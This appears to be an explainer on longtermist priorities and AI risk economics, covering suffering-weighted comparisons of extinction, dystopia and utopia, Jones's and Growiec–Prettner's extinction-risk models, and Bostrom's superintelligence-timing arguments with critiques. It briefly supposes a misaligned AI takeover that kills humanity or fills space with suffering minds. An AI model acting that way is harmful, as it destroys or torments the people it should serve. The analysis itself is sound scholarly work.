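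The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* justifies this research on the grounds that a powerful AI that is sadistic or spiteful could produce a future much worse than one with no value. If AI is misaligned, it would therefore be better for it to be indifferent to us. The experiments show that bad character traits can spread in unexpected ways, though it is hard to know how far the results apply to much more capable systems. The center's *Summer Update 2026* (July 2026) announced that this research would now focus on malevolent personas.

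The other project looks for ways to make conflict between AI systems less destructive. Two AIs might each commit to demanding 60% of some resource before either learns what the other has done. They could agree in advance to simulate a war if bargaining fails, and to accept its result instead of fighting a real one. Neither has to lower its demands or accept the other's idea of a fair split. DiGiovanni, who leads this project, was one of the conceptual researchers who came to share Clifton's doubts, and he considers the approach unusually robust. But the Center reported in July 2026 that a lack of staff was limiting the project.

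Money is limited too. The Center on Long-Term Risk sought $400,000 for 2026 (*Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025*, 2025), and the Center for Reducing Suffering set a target of $200,000 (*CRS Fundraiser 2025*, 2025).

Cluelessness affects tractability, not scale. MacAskill cites the difficulty of making progress as one reason he leans towards making good futures better, although he gives suffering extra weight. His other reason is that he expects people to miss opportunities to create good things more often than they create bad ones.

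### How the three problems change in size

The table applies these views to the running example. The probability of survival is 0.80, and 95% of surviving futures are happy and worth 0.10. The other 5% contain misery as intense as that happiness and on the same scale, so they are worth −0.10 before suffering gets any extra weight. Preventing extinction means eliminating the 20% extinction risk, preventing dystopia means making the miserable futures happy, and creating utopia means making the happy futures as good as the best feasible one.

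| View | Preventing extinction | Preventing dystopia | Creating utopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering counts the same as happiness | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.684 |
| Suffering counts 4 times as much | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.684 |
| Suffering counts 10 times as much | 0.009 | 0.044 | 0.684 |
| Suffering counts 19 times as much | 0 | 0.080 | 0.684 |
| New happy lives have no value | −0.001 | 0.004 | 0 |

Preventing dystopia becomes a larger problem than preventing extinction once suffering counts more than 3 times as much as happiness, and MacAskill's whole range is above that point. Creating utopia remains the largest problem until the weight reaches 170, but it falls from about 86 times as large as preventing dystopia at equal weights to about 16 times as large at a weight of 10. The last row, which leaves out people alive today, also applies to someone who thinks only suffering counts. For that person,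 preventing dystopia is the only one of the three worth doing for its own sake. Under a lexical view, preventing dystopia takes priority over the other two if the misery is extreme, but creating utopia is still worth something.

The results are much more sensitive to the weight on suffering if the dystopia could be as large as the best feasible future and worth −1 before any extra weight. Survival then becomes worse than extinction at a weight of only 1.9. At MacAskill's weight of 4, survival is worthwhile only if fewer than about 2.4% of surviving futures are this bad. At his weight of 10, the limit is about 1%. Pettigrew's cautious donor reached a similar conclusion about survival without giving suffering any extra weight.

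On suffering-focused views, an AI takeover is therefore a smaller problem than it is under equal weighting if a misaligned AI would probably kill everyone and create nothing that can feel. It is a much larger problem if the AI might fill space with minds that suffer.

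## How much extinction risk would a risk-averse society accept for AI's economic gains?

A society that wanted only to get richer should accept an extinction risk of roughly 2% to 5% for AI that makes the economy grow five times as fast, if extra wealth adds as little to comfortable lives as many economists think. If the AI also halved death rates, the same society should accept more than 25%. These estimates come from the Stanford economist Charles Jones. His paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), uses simple models to show what the answer depends on, without claiming to settle whether AI development should stop.

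### When does extra wealth stop helping?

Jones values a year of life with CRRA utility, a standard formula for diminishing returns (the letters stand for constant relative risk aversion):

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1

Here c is a person's yearly consumption, with today's US average set at 1, and death has the value 0. The constant ū sets how much better it is to be alive than dead. The parameter γ (gamma) sets how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as consumption rises. With a γ of 1 (log utility), a person would be indifferent to a coin flip between doubling and halving her consumption. With a γ of 2 she would give up 20% of her consumption to avoid the flip, and with a γ of 3 she would give up 31%.

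To set ū, Jones starts from the usual US value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old. That comes to about $250,000 per remaining year, or six times average yearly consumption. A year of life at today's consumption therefore has a value of 6.

| γ | Today | Consumption doubled | Consumption 55 times as high | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6.69 | 10.0 | None |
| 2 | 6 | 6.50 | 6.98 | 7 |
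| 3 | 6 | 6.38 | 6.50 | 6.5 |

When γ is above 1, the part of the formula that contains c is negative and shrinks towards zero as c rises, so the value of a year approaches ū but never exceeds it. With a γ of 2, the first doubling of consumption brings half the gain that unlimited wealth could bring. A gamble on unlimited wealth would be better than keeping today's consumption forever only if the risk of extinction were below 1 in 7.

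Log utility (γ = 1) has no upper limit, so unlimited wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature uses values of γ above 1.

Jones's planner is cautious because extra consumption adds less and less to each life. She maximises expected utility, so she gives no extra weight to bad outcomes as such. There is a ceiling on what consumption can add to each life, but not on the value of whole futures, and twice as many equally good lives are still worth twice as much to her.

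### How long to run a dangerous AI

In Jones's first model, a planner can run an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year. She decides in advance how long to run it. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and survivors then stay at the new level of consumption forever.

If another year of AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of losing everything, the planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because 10% divided by 1% is 10. Today the multiple is six. It rises as people get richer, slowly with log utility and much faster with higher risk aversion (γ).

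| γ | Best running time | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk | Rise in expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% | 12% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% | 0.7% |

Even with log utility, expected welfare rises by only 12% when the planner accepts a one in three chance of ending humanity.

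The results are also very sensitive to the yearly risk. With log utility, the best running time falls from 40 years to zero as the yearly risk rises from 1% to 1.67%. Above 1.67%, the planner should never switch the AI on, whatever her γ, because 10% divided by 1.67% is 6 and a year of life is already worth that much. Nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough to tell 1% from 1.67%, and Jones describes his own figures of 1% and 2% as "completely made up".

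People with less money have more to gain. Someone with a γ of 2 who consumes half the US average values a year of life at only 2.5 times her yearly consumption. At a yearly extinction risk of 2%, she would run the AI for about five years, accepting a total risk of 10%, while the average American would leave it off.

### Explosive growth and longer lives

Jones's second model treats extinction as a one-time risk that society takes when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. AI either raises growth to 10% or causes a singularity, which here means consumption immediately becomes infinite. It may also halve the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The planner discounts future welfare by 1% a year, after allowing for births. The table shows the highest extinction risk she should accept.

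| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth and half the deaths | Singularity and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With a γ of 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little more extinction risk than 10% growth does. The limit of 7.1% is half the earlier 1 in 7 because ordinary growth would bring people closer to the ceiling on utility anyway.

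Longer lives have a much larger effect. Deaths and discounting together reduce the weight of future welfare by 2% a year without AI, and by 1.5% a year if AI halves the death rate. This makes survival a third more valuable, which would justify a 25% risk of extinction even if AI made nobody richer.

Jones says that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". A longer life adds years and extinction takes them away, so neither is subject to the diminishing returns that apply to consumption. In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) illustrates this by saying that each person dies from either cancer or AI, and only the total risk matters. Bostrom has since examined a similar trade in a model of AI timing and human lifespans.

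Jones acknowledges that many people consider a 10% chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that this could justify lower limits on acceptable risk than his. The two are equally bad for someone who cares only about her own survival. But if a tenth of the population dies, the survivors can rebuild and have children, whereas extinction also prevents every later generation.

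### Does valuing future people lower the limit?

If AI only makes people richer, a planner who cares more about future generations accepts less extinction risk. With a γ of 2 and a singularity, reducing the discount rate from 1% to −0.45% (the rate is negative because it allows for births) lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

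This happens because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. Future welfare is then discounted at 0.05% a year instead of 0.55%, which makes the future 11 times as valuable if humanity survives. If equal expected gains count equally, an elevenfold gain justifies an extinction risk of up to 10 in 11. The result depends more on the number of future people than on how long each lives.

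Jones gives another example without endless population growth. If the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans, the population eventually doubles. A planner who doesn't discount the future would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for that.

Both examples assume that extra people add the same value no matter how many already exist. The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* tests this assumption by supposing that AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The planner accepts a 52% risk if value is proportional to population, 36% if it rises with the logarithm of population, and only 8% if it follows a CRRA formula with a ceiling. Longer lives therefore justify large risks only if the value of extra years of life doesn't diminish the way that of extra consumption does.

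### Ordinary growth and pauses

Jones's first model assumes that the economy stops growing when the AI is off. Tom Houlden (2024) changes this in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* by adding ordinary growth of 2% a year. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth under AI and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 to 15 years, and the total extinction risk falls from about 31% to 14%. Both fall because AI now adds only eight percentage points to growth, and extinction would also destroy the growth that would have happened without AI. The change makes little difference if AI brings growth of 30% a year.

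Houlden also considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. He finds that the pause raises the total value of the future by 3.27% in the best case. It is worthwhile only when γ is low and either the planner discounts the future very little or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. Otherwise, the loss from delaying growth exceeds the benefit of added safety.

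He then let the planner choose how long to pause, with the risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In his original results, the best choice was a pause of 5 years in one case and 13 years in another, but no pause in many others. In August 2025 he reported that his code had sometimes settled on a choice that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is best in more cases. Houlden warns against taking any of these numbers literally. The benefit of a pause depends on what safety researchers achieve during it.

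### Lower limits and large safety budgets

Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach much more cautious conclusions in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Their April 2026 revision assumes that AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and that the planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year. With log utility, the planner accepts up to a 45% risk of immediate extinction. The limit falls to 0.28% with a γ of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, and to about 0.001% with a γ of 2.

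Much of the gap between these limits and Jones's comes from the different values the two papers place on being alive. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times what they would need for life to be better than death. With a γ of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's paper. With Jones's value of life and everything else unchanged, the acceptable risk would be about 16% instead of 0.28%. The very low limits are therefore weaker evidence for caution than they seem.

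Growiec and Prettner's argument for spending on safety is less sensitive to γ. Even with log utility, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to eliminate a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This is consistent with accepting a 45% risk when the only alternative is to forgo AI, because a planner who thinks AI is worth a large gamble can still be willing to give up a lot to reduce the risk.

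Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion based on the interests of people alive today. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US economic output per person. Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending 5% of output each year, depending on how effectively the spending reduces the risk. In most scenarios Jones considers, spending at least 1% is justified even if future generations count for nothing. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

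### Can faster growth lower the total risk?

Jones's models assume that humanity faces no risk of extinction if it never uses AI. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that existing technology may already be dangerous, so developing nothing new may be dangerous too. They distinguish state risk, which comes from being at a particular level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing something new. The danger of nuclear war is a state risk because it recurs every year that the weapons exist.

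If state risk is the main danger, faster progress can make humanity safer. Suppose humanity has to pass through a technological stage with a 0.1% risk of extinction each year. If this takes 100 years, the total risk is about 9.5%, but at twice the speed it is about 4.9%. If humanity stayed at that stage forever, it would eventually go extinct.

Wealth can also make people more willing to pay for safety. As consumption rises, giving up a little of it hurts less, and people have a more valuable future to protect. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that the yearly risk can therefore rise and then fall. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some economists expect for pollution.

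In the paper's main model, humanity can survive indefinitely only if γ is above 1. Otherwise, people value further consumption so much that the yearly risk doesn't fall fast enough. The diminishing returns that make a rich society reluctant to gamble on AI also lead it to spend more on safety.

The benefit of faster growth can still be small. In a simulation with a γ of 1.5 and a current extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

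These results help the case for AI only if AI shortens a dangerous period or makes it safer. If most of the danger comes from creating a superintelligent AI for the first time, creating it sooner doesn't avoid it. In Jones's models, the risk from each step in technology doesn't depend on how fast the step is taken, so going faster doesn't change the total risk. If haste makes each step more dangerous, going faster can increase the total.

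In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may well be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate can be finite if transition risk rises more than proportionally with speed, but it is above zero as long as there is any state risk. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation but a much weaker one against slowing AI in particular, because the 2024 version assumes that all technologies speed up together and that governments respond well to danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that their argument doesn't count against regulating risky technologies.

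Jones's second model could also include state risk. If humanity faced a 0.1% risk of extinction each year and AI would eliminate it, that benefit alone would justify accepting about a 5% extinction risk from AI. Growiec and Prettner reply that AI probably endangers humanity far more than all other extinction risks combined. That is a good answer to the state-risk argument, but it doesn't address Jones's stronger case, in which AI prevents ordinary deaths from disease.

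### What the models leave out

The planner's limit may have little influence, because companies and political leaders will make many of the decisions. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. If the market is large enough, the firms race to build human-level AI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. Growiec and Prettner add that the people in charge may be much less afraid of existential risk than the average person.

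The estimates of γ also come from ordinary economic behaviour, such as how people spread their spending over time, so they may not describe how humanity should weigh its own extinction. Houlden reports another worry, which he credits to Trammell, that new products may raise the ceiling. An infinitely rich person a thousand years ago couldn't have bought antibiotics, and AI may create things that no amount of money can buy today. If so, the limits for a γ of 2 or 3 are too low.

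The models mainly measure how well off people are, with future welfare discounted, and most leave out settling space or creating new kinds of minds. This greatly affects the comparison between Surviving and Flourishing. Suppose the only possible improvement were higher consumption for the same number of people. With a γ of 2, today's living standards would be worth 6/7 of the best possible, so Flourishing would be about 0.86. If Surviving is 0.80, eliminating the risk of catastrophe would gain 0.17, and perfecting the surviving futures would gain only 0.11. If Flourishing were 0.10 instead, eliminating the risk would gain one thirty-sixth as much as perfecting the surviving futures. Someone who values additional good lives can still hold that lower estimate, because a ceiling on each person's consumption benefits doesn't limit how many good lives there could be.

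Extinction is the worst outcome in all these models. With a γ of 2, someone choosing between today's consumption forever and a gamble on unlimited wealth should accept up to a 14% chance of extinction. If the bad outcome were lasting misery, as bad as unlimited wealth is good, she should accept at most a 7% chance of it.

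## Can risk aversion favour building superintelligence sooner?

Risk aversion can favour building superintelligence sooner if going without it is more dangerous. It counts against whichever option has the worse or likelier bad outcomes, and the status quo has bad outcomes too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that because everyone alive today is going to die, even a high risk of AI catastrophe is often worth accepting for their sake. But in his models, the danger of waiting is the reason to move faster. Risk aversion lengthens the optimal delay, and concern for future generations lengthens it much more.

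### When the status quo is the gamble

Suppose that without superintelligence, humanity has a 30% chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes this century, and a future worth 0.12 if it avoids one. Superintelligence would remove those other risks but bring a 20% risk of its own, and the future would be worth 0.10 if humanity survived. Going without superintelligence has the higher expected value, at 0.084 against 0.080. But if the risk function r(p) = p² is applied to the probability of avoiding catastrophe, the values become 0.059 for going without and 0.064 for building it, so a risk-averse person would build it.

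The example depends on the 30% risk from other causes. If that risk were only 5%, going without superintelligence would be better on expected value, and by a wider margin under caution. If Growiec and Prettner are right that AI is by far the greater danger, caution about humanity's survival favours holding back. Bostrom's argument avoids this problem because it relies on deaths from ageing and disease, which are certain.

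### Surgery for a fatal illness

Bostrom compares AI development to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient's risk of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up. The operation is much more dangerous on the day, but if it succeeds, she gains many healthy years. The disease stands for the causes of death that people already face, which kill 170,000 people a day.

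Bostrom takes a person-affecting perspective, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes they have 40 years left on average. He supposes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If superintelligence goes badly, everyone dies at once.

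In the simplest model, humanity must launch superintelligence now or never. People have on average 40 years left to live without it and 1,400 if it succeeds. If launching carries a risk x of immediate death, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. The limit falls to 33% if success would add only 20 years to people's lives. As in Jones's models, longer lives can justify much more risk than extra wealth can.

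If the AI risk is 20%, this makes never building superintelligence the larger problem for someone who counts only existing people. Eliminating the risk would add 280 years to each person's life expectancy, while never building superintelligence would reduce it by 1,080 years, nearly four times as much.

### Diminishing returns to extra years

A person may value her next ten years more than ten years much later in a very long life. Bostrom represents this by applying the CRRA formula to years of life. Estimates from health economics suggest a gamma of 0.15 to 0.35, and he uses 0.26 as his main value.

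In a simplified calculation where T more years of life are worth T^(1−γ), launching now is better than never launching when the risk is below 1 − (40/1,400)^(1−γ). The last column of the table gives the guaranteed number of years that a person would value as much as a coin flip between 40 more years and immediate death.

| γ | Highest acceptable risk | Certain years worth the coin flip |
|---|---|---|
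| 0 | 97% | 20 |
| 0.26 | 93% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 10 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 0.04 (two weeks) |

Critics can fairly say that a gamma of 0.26 is low. It comes from people's choices about lifespans they can imagine, and 1,400 years is far outside that range. But a gamma high enough to bring the limit down to 30% has strange results for ordinary choices. Someone with a gamma of 0.9 would rather live for three weeks and then die than take an even chance of 40 more years. (Jones's gammas of 2 and 3 aren't comparable, because they apply to a person's yearly consumption and not to the length of her life.)

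Buchak's theory gives similar results. If we treat the two life expectancies as fixed amounts, r(p) = p² also sets the limit at 83%, and a risk function close to the most cautious she considers reasonable sets it at 76%. The limit stays high even with considerable caution because the longer life expectancy is 35 times the shorter one.

Discounting the future lowers the limit more than a gamma of 0.26 does. If people value each year of life 3% less than the year before, life after a successful launch is worth only 1.8 times as much as life without one, and the limit falls from 97% to 44%. It rises to 72% if success also makes life twice as good. Adding the gamma of 0.26 lowers it to 61%.

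### How long should people wait?

Humanity can also launch later, after more safety research. A patient might likewise postpone surgery until a better surgeon is available, at the risk of dying first. In Bostrom's basic timing model, existing people die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year, and safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. They should launch when the risk has fallen to:

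(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (0.025), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (about 0.0007), and s is the continuous rate at which research lowers the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, s is about 0.105 and people should launch once the risk is down to 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, it takes eight months to fall that far.

The next table shows the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when the risk falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, except that the last row replaces the gamma of 0.26.

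| Assumption | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after success | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Diminishing returns, with γ = 0.26 | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| Stronger diminishing returns, with γ = 0.35 | 1.9 years | 9.0 years | 13.0 years |

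Discounting lengthens the wait when success only makes life longer, because most of the extra years are far away. If success also makes life much better, discounting can shorten the wait, because impatient people want the better life soon. Diminishing returns make people less willing to risk the years they already have, so risk aversion lengthens the wait. In the same model, a gamma of 0.9 would lengthen the 1.1-year wait to about six and a half years.

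Faster safety progress can either lengthen or shorten the best wait. If the initial risk is 80% and all years count equally, people should launch immediately when there is no progress, since waiting wouldn't reduce the risk. They should wait about 14 years if the risk falls by 1% or 10% a year. But if it falls by 99% a year, they should wait only about 13 months, because by then nearly all the risk is gone.

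The constant death rate of 2.5% a year makes waiting look worse than it is. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. Most people are decades away from the ages at which they are most likely to die. If we use 0.8% in his formula and keep the 10% rate of safety progress, people should launch when the risk falls to 6%, not 19%. Starting from a 20% risk, the best wait is then about 11 years instead of eight months. It would be somewhat shorter in practice, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age.

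### A short pause near the end

Bostrom's more detailed models split the wait into the time before anyone can build AI at the level in question and any pause between then and large-scale deployment. He expects safety research to speed up when researchers can study the actual system and use it in their work, then slow again after a year or so, once they have solved the easier problems.

In one of his scenarios, the capability arrives in five years and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the following year, then 5% and eventually 2%. With discounting, better lives and a gamma of 0.26, the best pause is about four months if the initial risk was 5%, nine months if it was 20%, and 1.3 years if it was 50%. In the last case, the risk at launch would still be about 20%.

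If people could also speed up the first stage, Bostrom's model favours doing so. For an initial risk of 20% or 50% in the same scenario, the best policy in the model is to reach the capability at once, then pause for 1.3 years. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The result depends on the assumption that safety research achieves much more after the capability exists than before.

A fixed pause is a poor plan if people can learn how dangerous the system is. Bostrom also models a case where the risk could be anywhere from 1% to 99% and periodic tests give some evidence about it. People launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the average wait by two years, but the risk at launch rises slightly.

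Medical progress without superintelligence would make waiting less harmful. If death rates fell to the post-launch level as soon as the capability existed, the best pause in the five-year scenario with an initial risk of 80% would rise from 2.2 to 7.4 years, or to 22 years if people also discounted the future half as much. One reader objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such progress is. Bostrom replied that progress on ageing has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which is another reason to pause as late as possible.

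He also warns that pauses can backfire:

- A pause that comes too early may seem pointless, which would make people less willing to pause later.
- An exemption for national security could move AI development into the military.
- Progress in chips and algorithms might continue during the pause and lead to a sudden jump in capabilities afterwards.
- A temporary ban could become permanent.

He considers the danger smallest when a leading developer pauses and uses up some of its head start, because such a pause ends by itself when competitors catch up. But he acknowledges that current leads are only a few months. Another reader replied that most of the dangers on his list come from failed pauses, so they are reasons to design a pause well. That is fair, but governments may not manage to do so.

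### Priority for the worst-off

Prioritarianism differs from risk aversion in giving extra weight to badly off people rather than to bad outcomes. Bostrom argues that it favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and many of them will die if they wait for a safer system. With a gamma of 0.5, someone with one year to live should accept a 97% risk to launch now rather than never, while a child with 70 years left should accept 78%. Giving extra weight to the dying person's interests moves the best overall launch date closer to the date that is best for her.

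The argument depends on who counts as badly off. An example from Bostrom suggests comparing people's total lifespans, in which case old people aren't better off just because they have already had more life. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. It seems wrong to favour the 10-year-old just because he has lived less so far. If we compare their total lifespans, their claims are equal.

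Another view is that a life is complete at about 70 and later years add little. On this view, superintelligence can benefit a 30-year-old who expects to reach 70 only by making her life better, not by extending it. If it would make her life twice as good, she should accept a risk of up to 50% rather than 97%. Bostrom thinks people hold this view because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

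That is good evidence that life after 70 has value, but Bostrom's argument has another weakness. He judges how badly off people are by what they can expect without superintelligence. If a launch fails, the people whose lives turn out worst are the children it kills. A prioritarian who judges by how lives actually turn out therefore has a reason to wait for a safer system, and that reason partly offsets the urgency of treating people who are dying now.

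### What do people actually want?

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that most people's preferences are nothing like the ones in Bostrom's models. He thinks that if people were asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, most would reject even 1% and find the question absurd. To get a limit of 1% from the simplified formula, gamma would have to be above 0.99, and no one's ordinary choices about their own life suggest a value that high. If Häggström is right about what people would say, the likelier explanation is that they care about more than their own remaining years.

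Jan Kulveit objected in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people want their children to have happy lives, and many want the world not to end, even after their own deaths. Bostrom replied that concern for children and grandchildren favours waiting, but concern for parents and grandparents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel. His reply doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue, which also favours waiting and has no opposite wish to cancel it.

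Häggström also criticises Bostrom for leaving out consent. A heart patient decides for herself whether to have surgery, whereas a few companies or governments would decide for everyone whether to launch. Häggström would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree to a launch. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is a reasonable defence of the models, but it means even a correct estimate of the best launch date wouldn't give anyone the right to act on it.

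Another commenter pointed out that the models leave out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. If a failed launch led to 1,400 years of misery, as bad as the successful outcome is good, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 49% on expected value, and from 83% to 28% with r(p) = p².

### Everyone dying at once

Bostrom notes that the risk of catastrophe in his models could also represent the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. His models, like Jones's, therefore treat a 20% chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that a random fifth of humanity dies.

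One reader used this to attack the 97% figure, arguing that if a 97% risk of extinction were acceptable, it would be just as acceptable to kill 97% of people to give the rest 1,400 years each, which nearly everyone would find horrible. The reader added that launching superintelligence at that risk is even worse, because there is a 97% chance that nobody survives, while the survivors of the killing could have descendants.

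Bostrom replied that 97% is only the risk below which a launch raises life expectancy, not the risk that is acceptable. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that a lottery would leave some people with far longer lives than others. These are good reasons to object more to the lottery than to the launch, but they don't explain why the launch would be acceptable at such a risk. They also leave out that some people would survive the lottery but nobody would survive a failed launch, which is the difference that matters most to anyone who cares about humanity's future.

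Caution makes some difference even if only existing people count. If a known share of humanity dies, the total number of years people live is nearly certain, so a person who is cautious about that total keeps her limit at 97%. If everyone lives or dies together, the total is a gamble, and with r(p) = p² her limit falls to 83%. Ordinary deaths, though terrible for each person and those who love them, belong to the first case because they happen separately and humanity carries on.

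### When future generations count

Bostrom told commenters that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting perspective as the correct one. He considers it one part of a more plausible view and worth studying separately. He set aside an analysis that counts future generations and said it might never get done. Häggström objects that this lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions while still publishing them, and that policymakers may take those conclusions literally.

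Others rejected the perspective itself. One commenter said it implies that every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality. On the simplest model, a 3% chance of success would have been enough. Bostrom answered that governments act more as if they served their current citizens than as if they served all possible future people equally. The commenter replied, correctly, that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Even a little concern for the future changes the results a lot.

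One reader measured this by rerunning Bostrom's basic timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. Every launch moved back by at least four years. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait before launch rose from eight months to 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%. People would still expect to live 1,008 more years, compared with 1,120 if they considered only themselves.

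Someone who cares only about humanity's long-run survival can use a simpler model, which Bostrom credits to Binder (2021). Each year of waiting carries a background risk of extinction from other causes, while safety research lowers the risk from launching superintelligence. If a successful launch ends the background risk, humanity should launch when another year of research would raise the chance of success by the same proportion as the background risk would lower the chance of surviving that year.

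The table compares this model with Bostrom's. The initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year in every row.

| What makes waiting dangerous | Yearly risk | Launch when AI risk falls to | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of existing people, at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
| Deaths of existing people, at today's rate | 0.8% | 6% | 11 years |
| Extinction from other causes, high estimate | 1% | 9% | 8 years |
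| Extinction from other causes, lower estimate | 0.1% | 1% | 29 years |

In Binder's model, risk aversion has no effect on the best launch date because there are only two outcomes, success and extinction. Cautious and bold people both want the date with the highest chance of success. Risk aversion matters if waiting also changes how good the future is. For example, if a long delay would let more humane institutions shape superintelligence but leave humanity exposed to other risks, a cautious person would launch sooner than a bold one, accepting a somewhat worse future. If launching sooner would bring a better future but at higher risk, the cautious person would wait longer.

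Counting future generations removes most of the case for hurrying. Ordinary deaths, however many, don't threaten the existence of later generations, and Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. Two of his conclusions still hold. If other risks never fall to zero, humanity shouldn't wait forever for a perfectly safe system. And if safety research is most productive once the capability exists, that is the most valuable time to pause, though the pause should be longer than it would be if only people alive today counted.

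## What should someone do who is unsure which weighting is right?

Few people are certain how much suffering should count, whether value has a ceiling or how cautious to be about risk. This uncertainty is a good reason to give extra weight to preventing dystopia, but it doesn't show that averting extinction should count for more than an equal expected gain in the future's quality. Someone who is unsure could average the views she finds plausible, but the result depends heavily on how she puts them on a common scale.

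### Why averaging needs a common scale

To average across moral views, one multiplies an option's value on each view by one's credence in that view (the probability that it is right) and adds up the results. This resembles expected value, but Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) point out in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that moral views have no agreed unit, whereas a gambler can measure every outcome in dollars.

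Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give the example of quadrupling the population while halving average wellbeing. Total wellbeing doubles, so the change is good according to total utilitarianism but bad according to average utilitarianism. Someone torn between the two needs to know which mistake would be worse, and she can't learn that from either theory.

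Each theory fixes only the relative sizes of its own differences in value. As with the holiday destinations, multiplying all its values by ten changes none of its verdicts. But it would give that theory ten times as much influence in an average across theories. Some philosophers conclude that nobody can meaningfully compare values across theories.

### Three views of one choice

Moorhouse and MacAskill use three utilitarian views to show how much the scale matters. The first puts no limit on how good or bad a future can be, the second limits both, and the third limits only how good it can be.

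| View | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Ceiling and floor | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Ceiling only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

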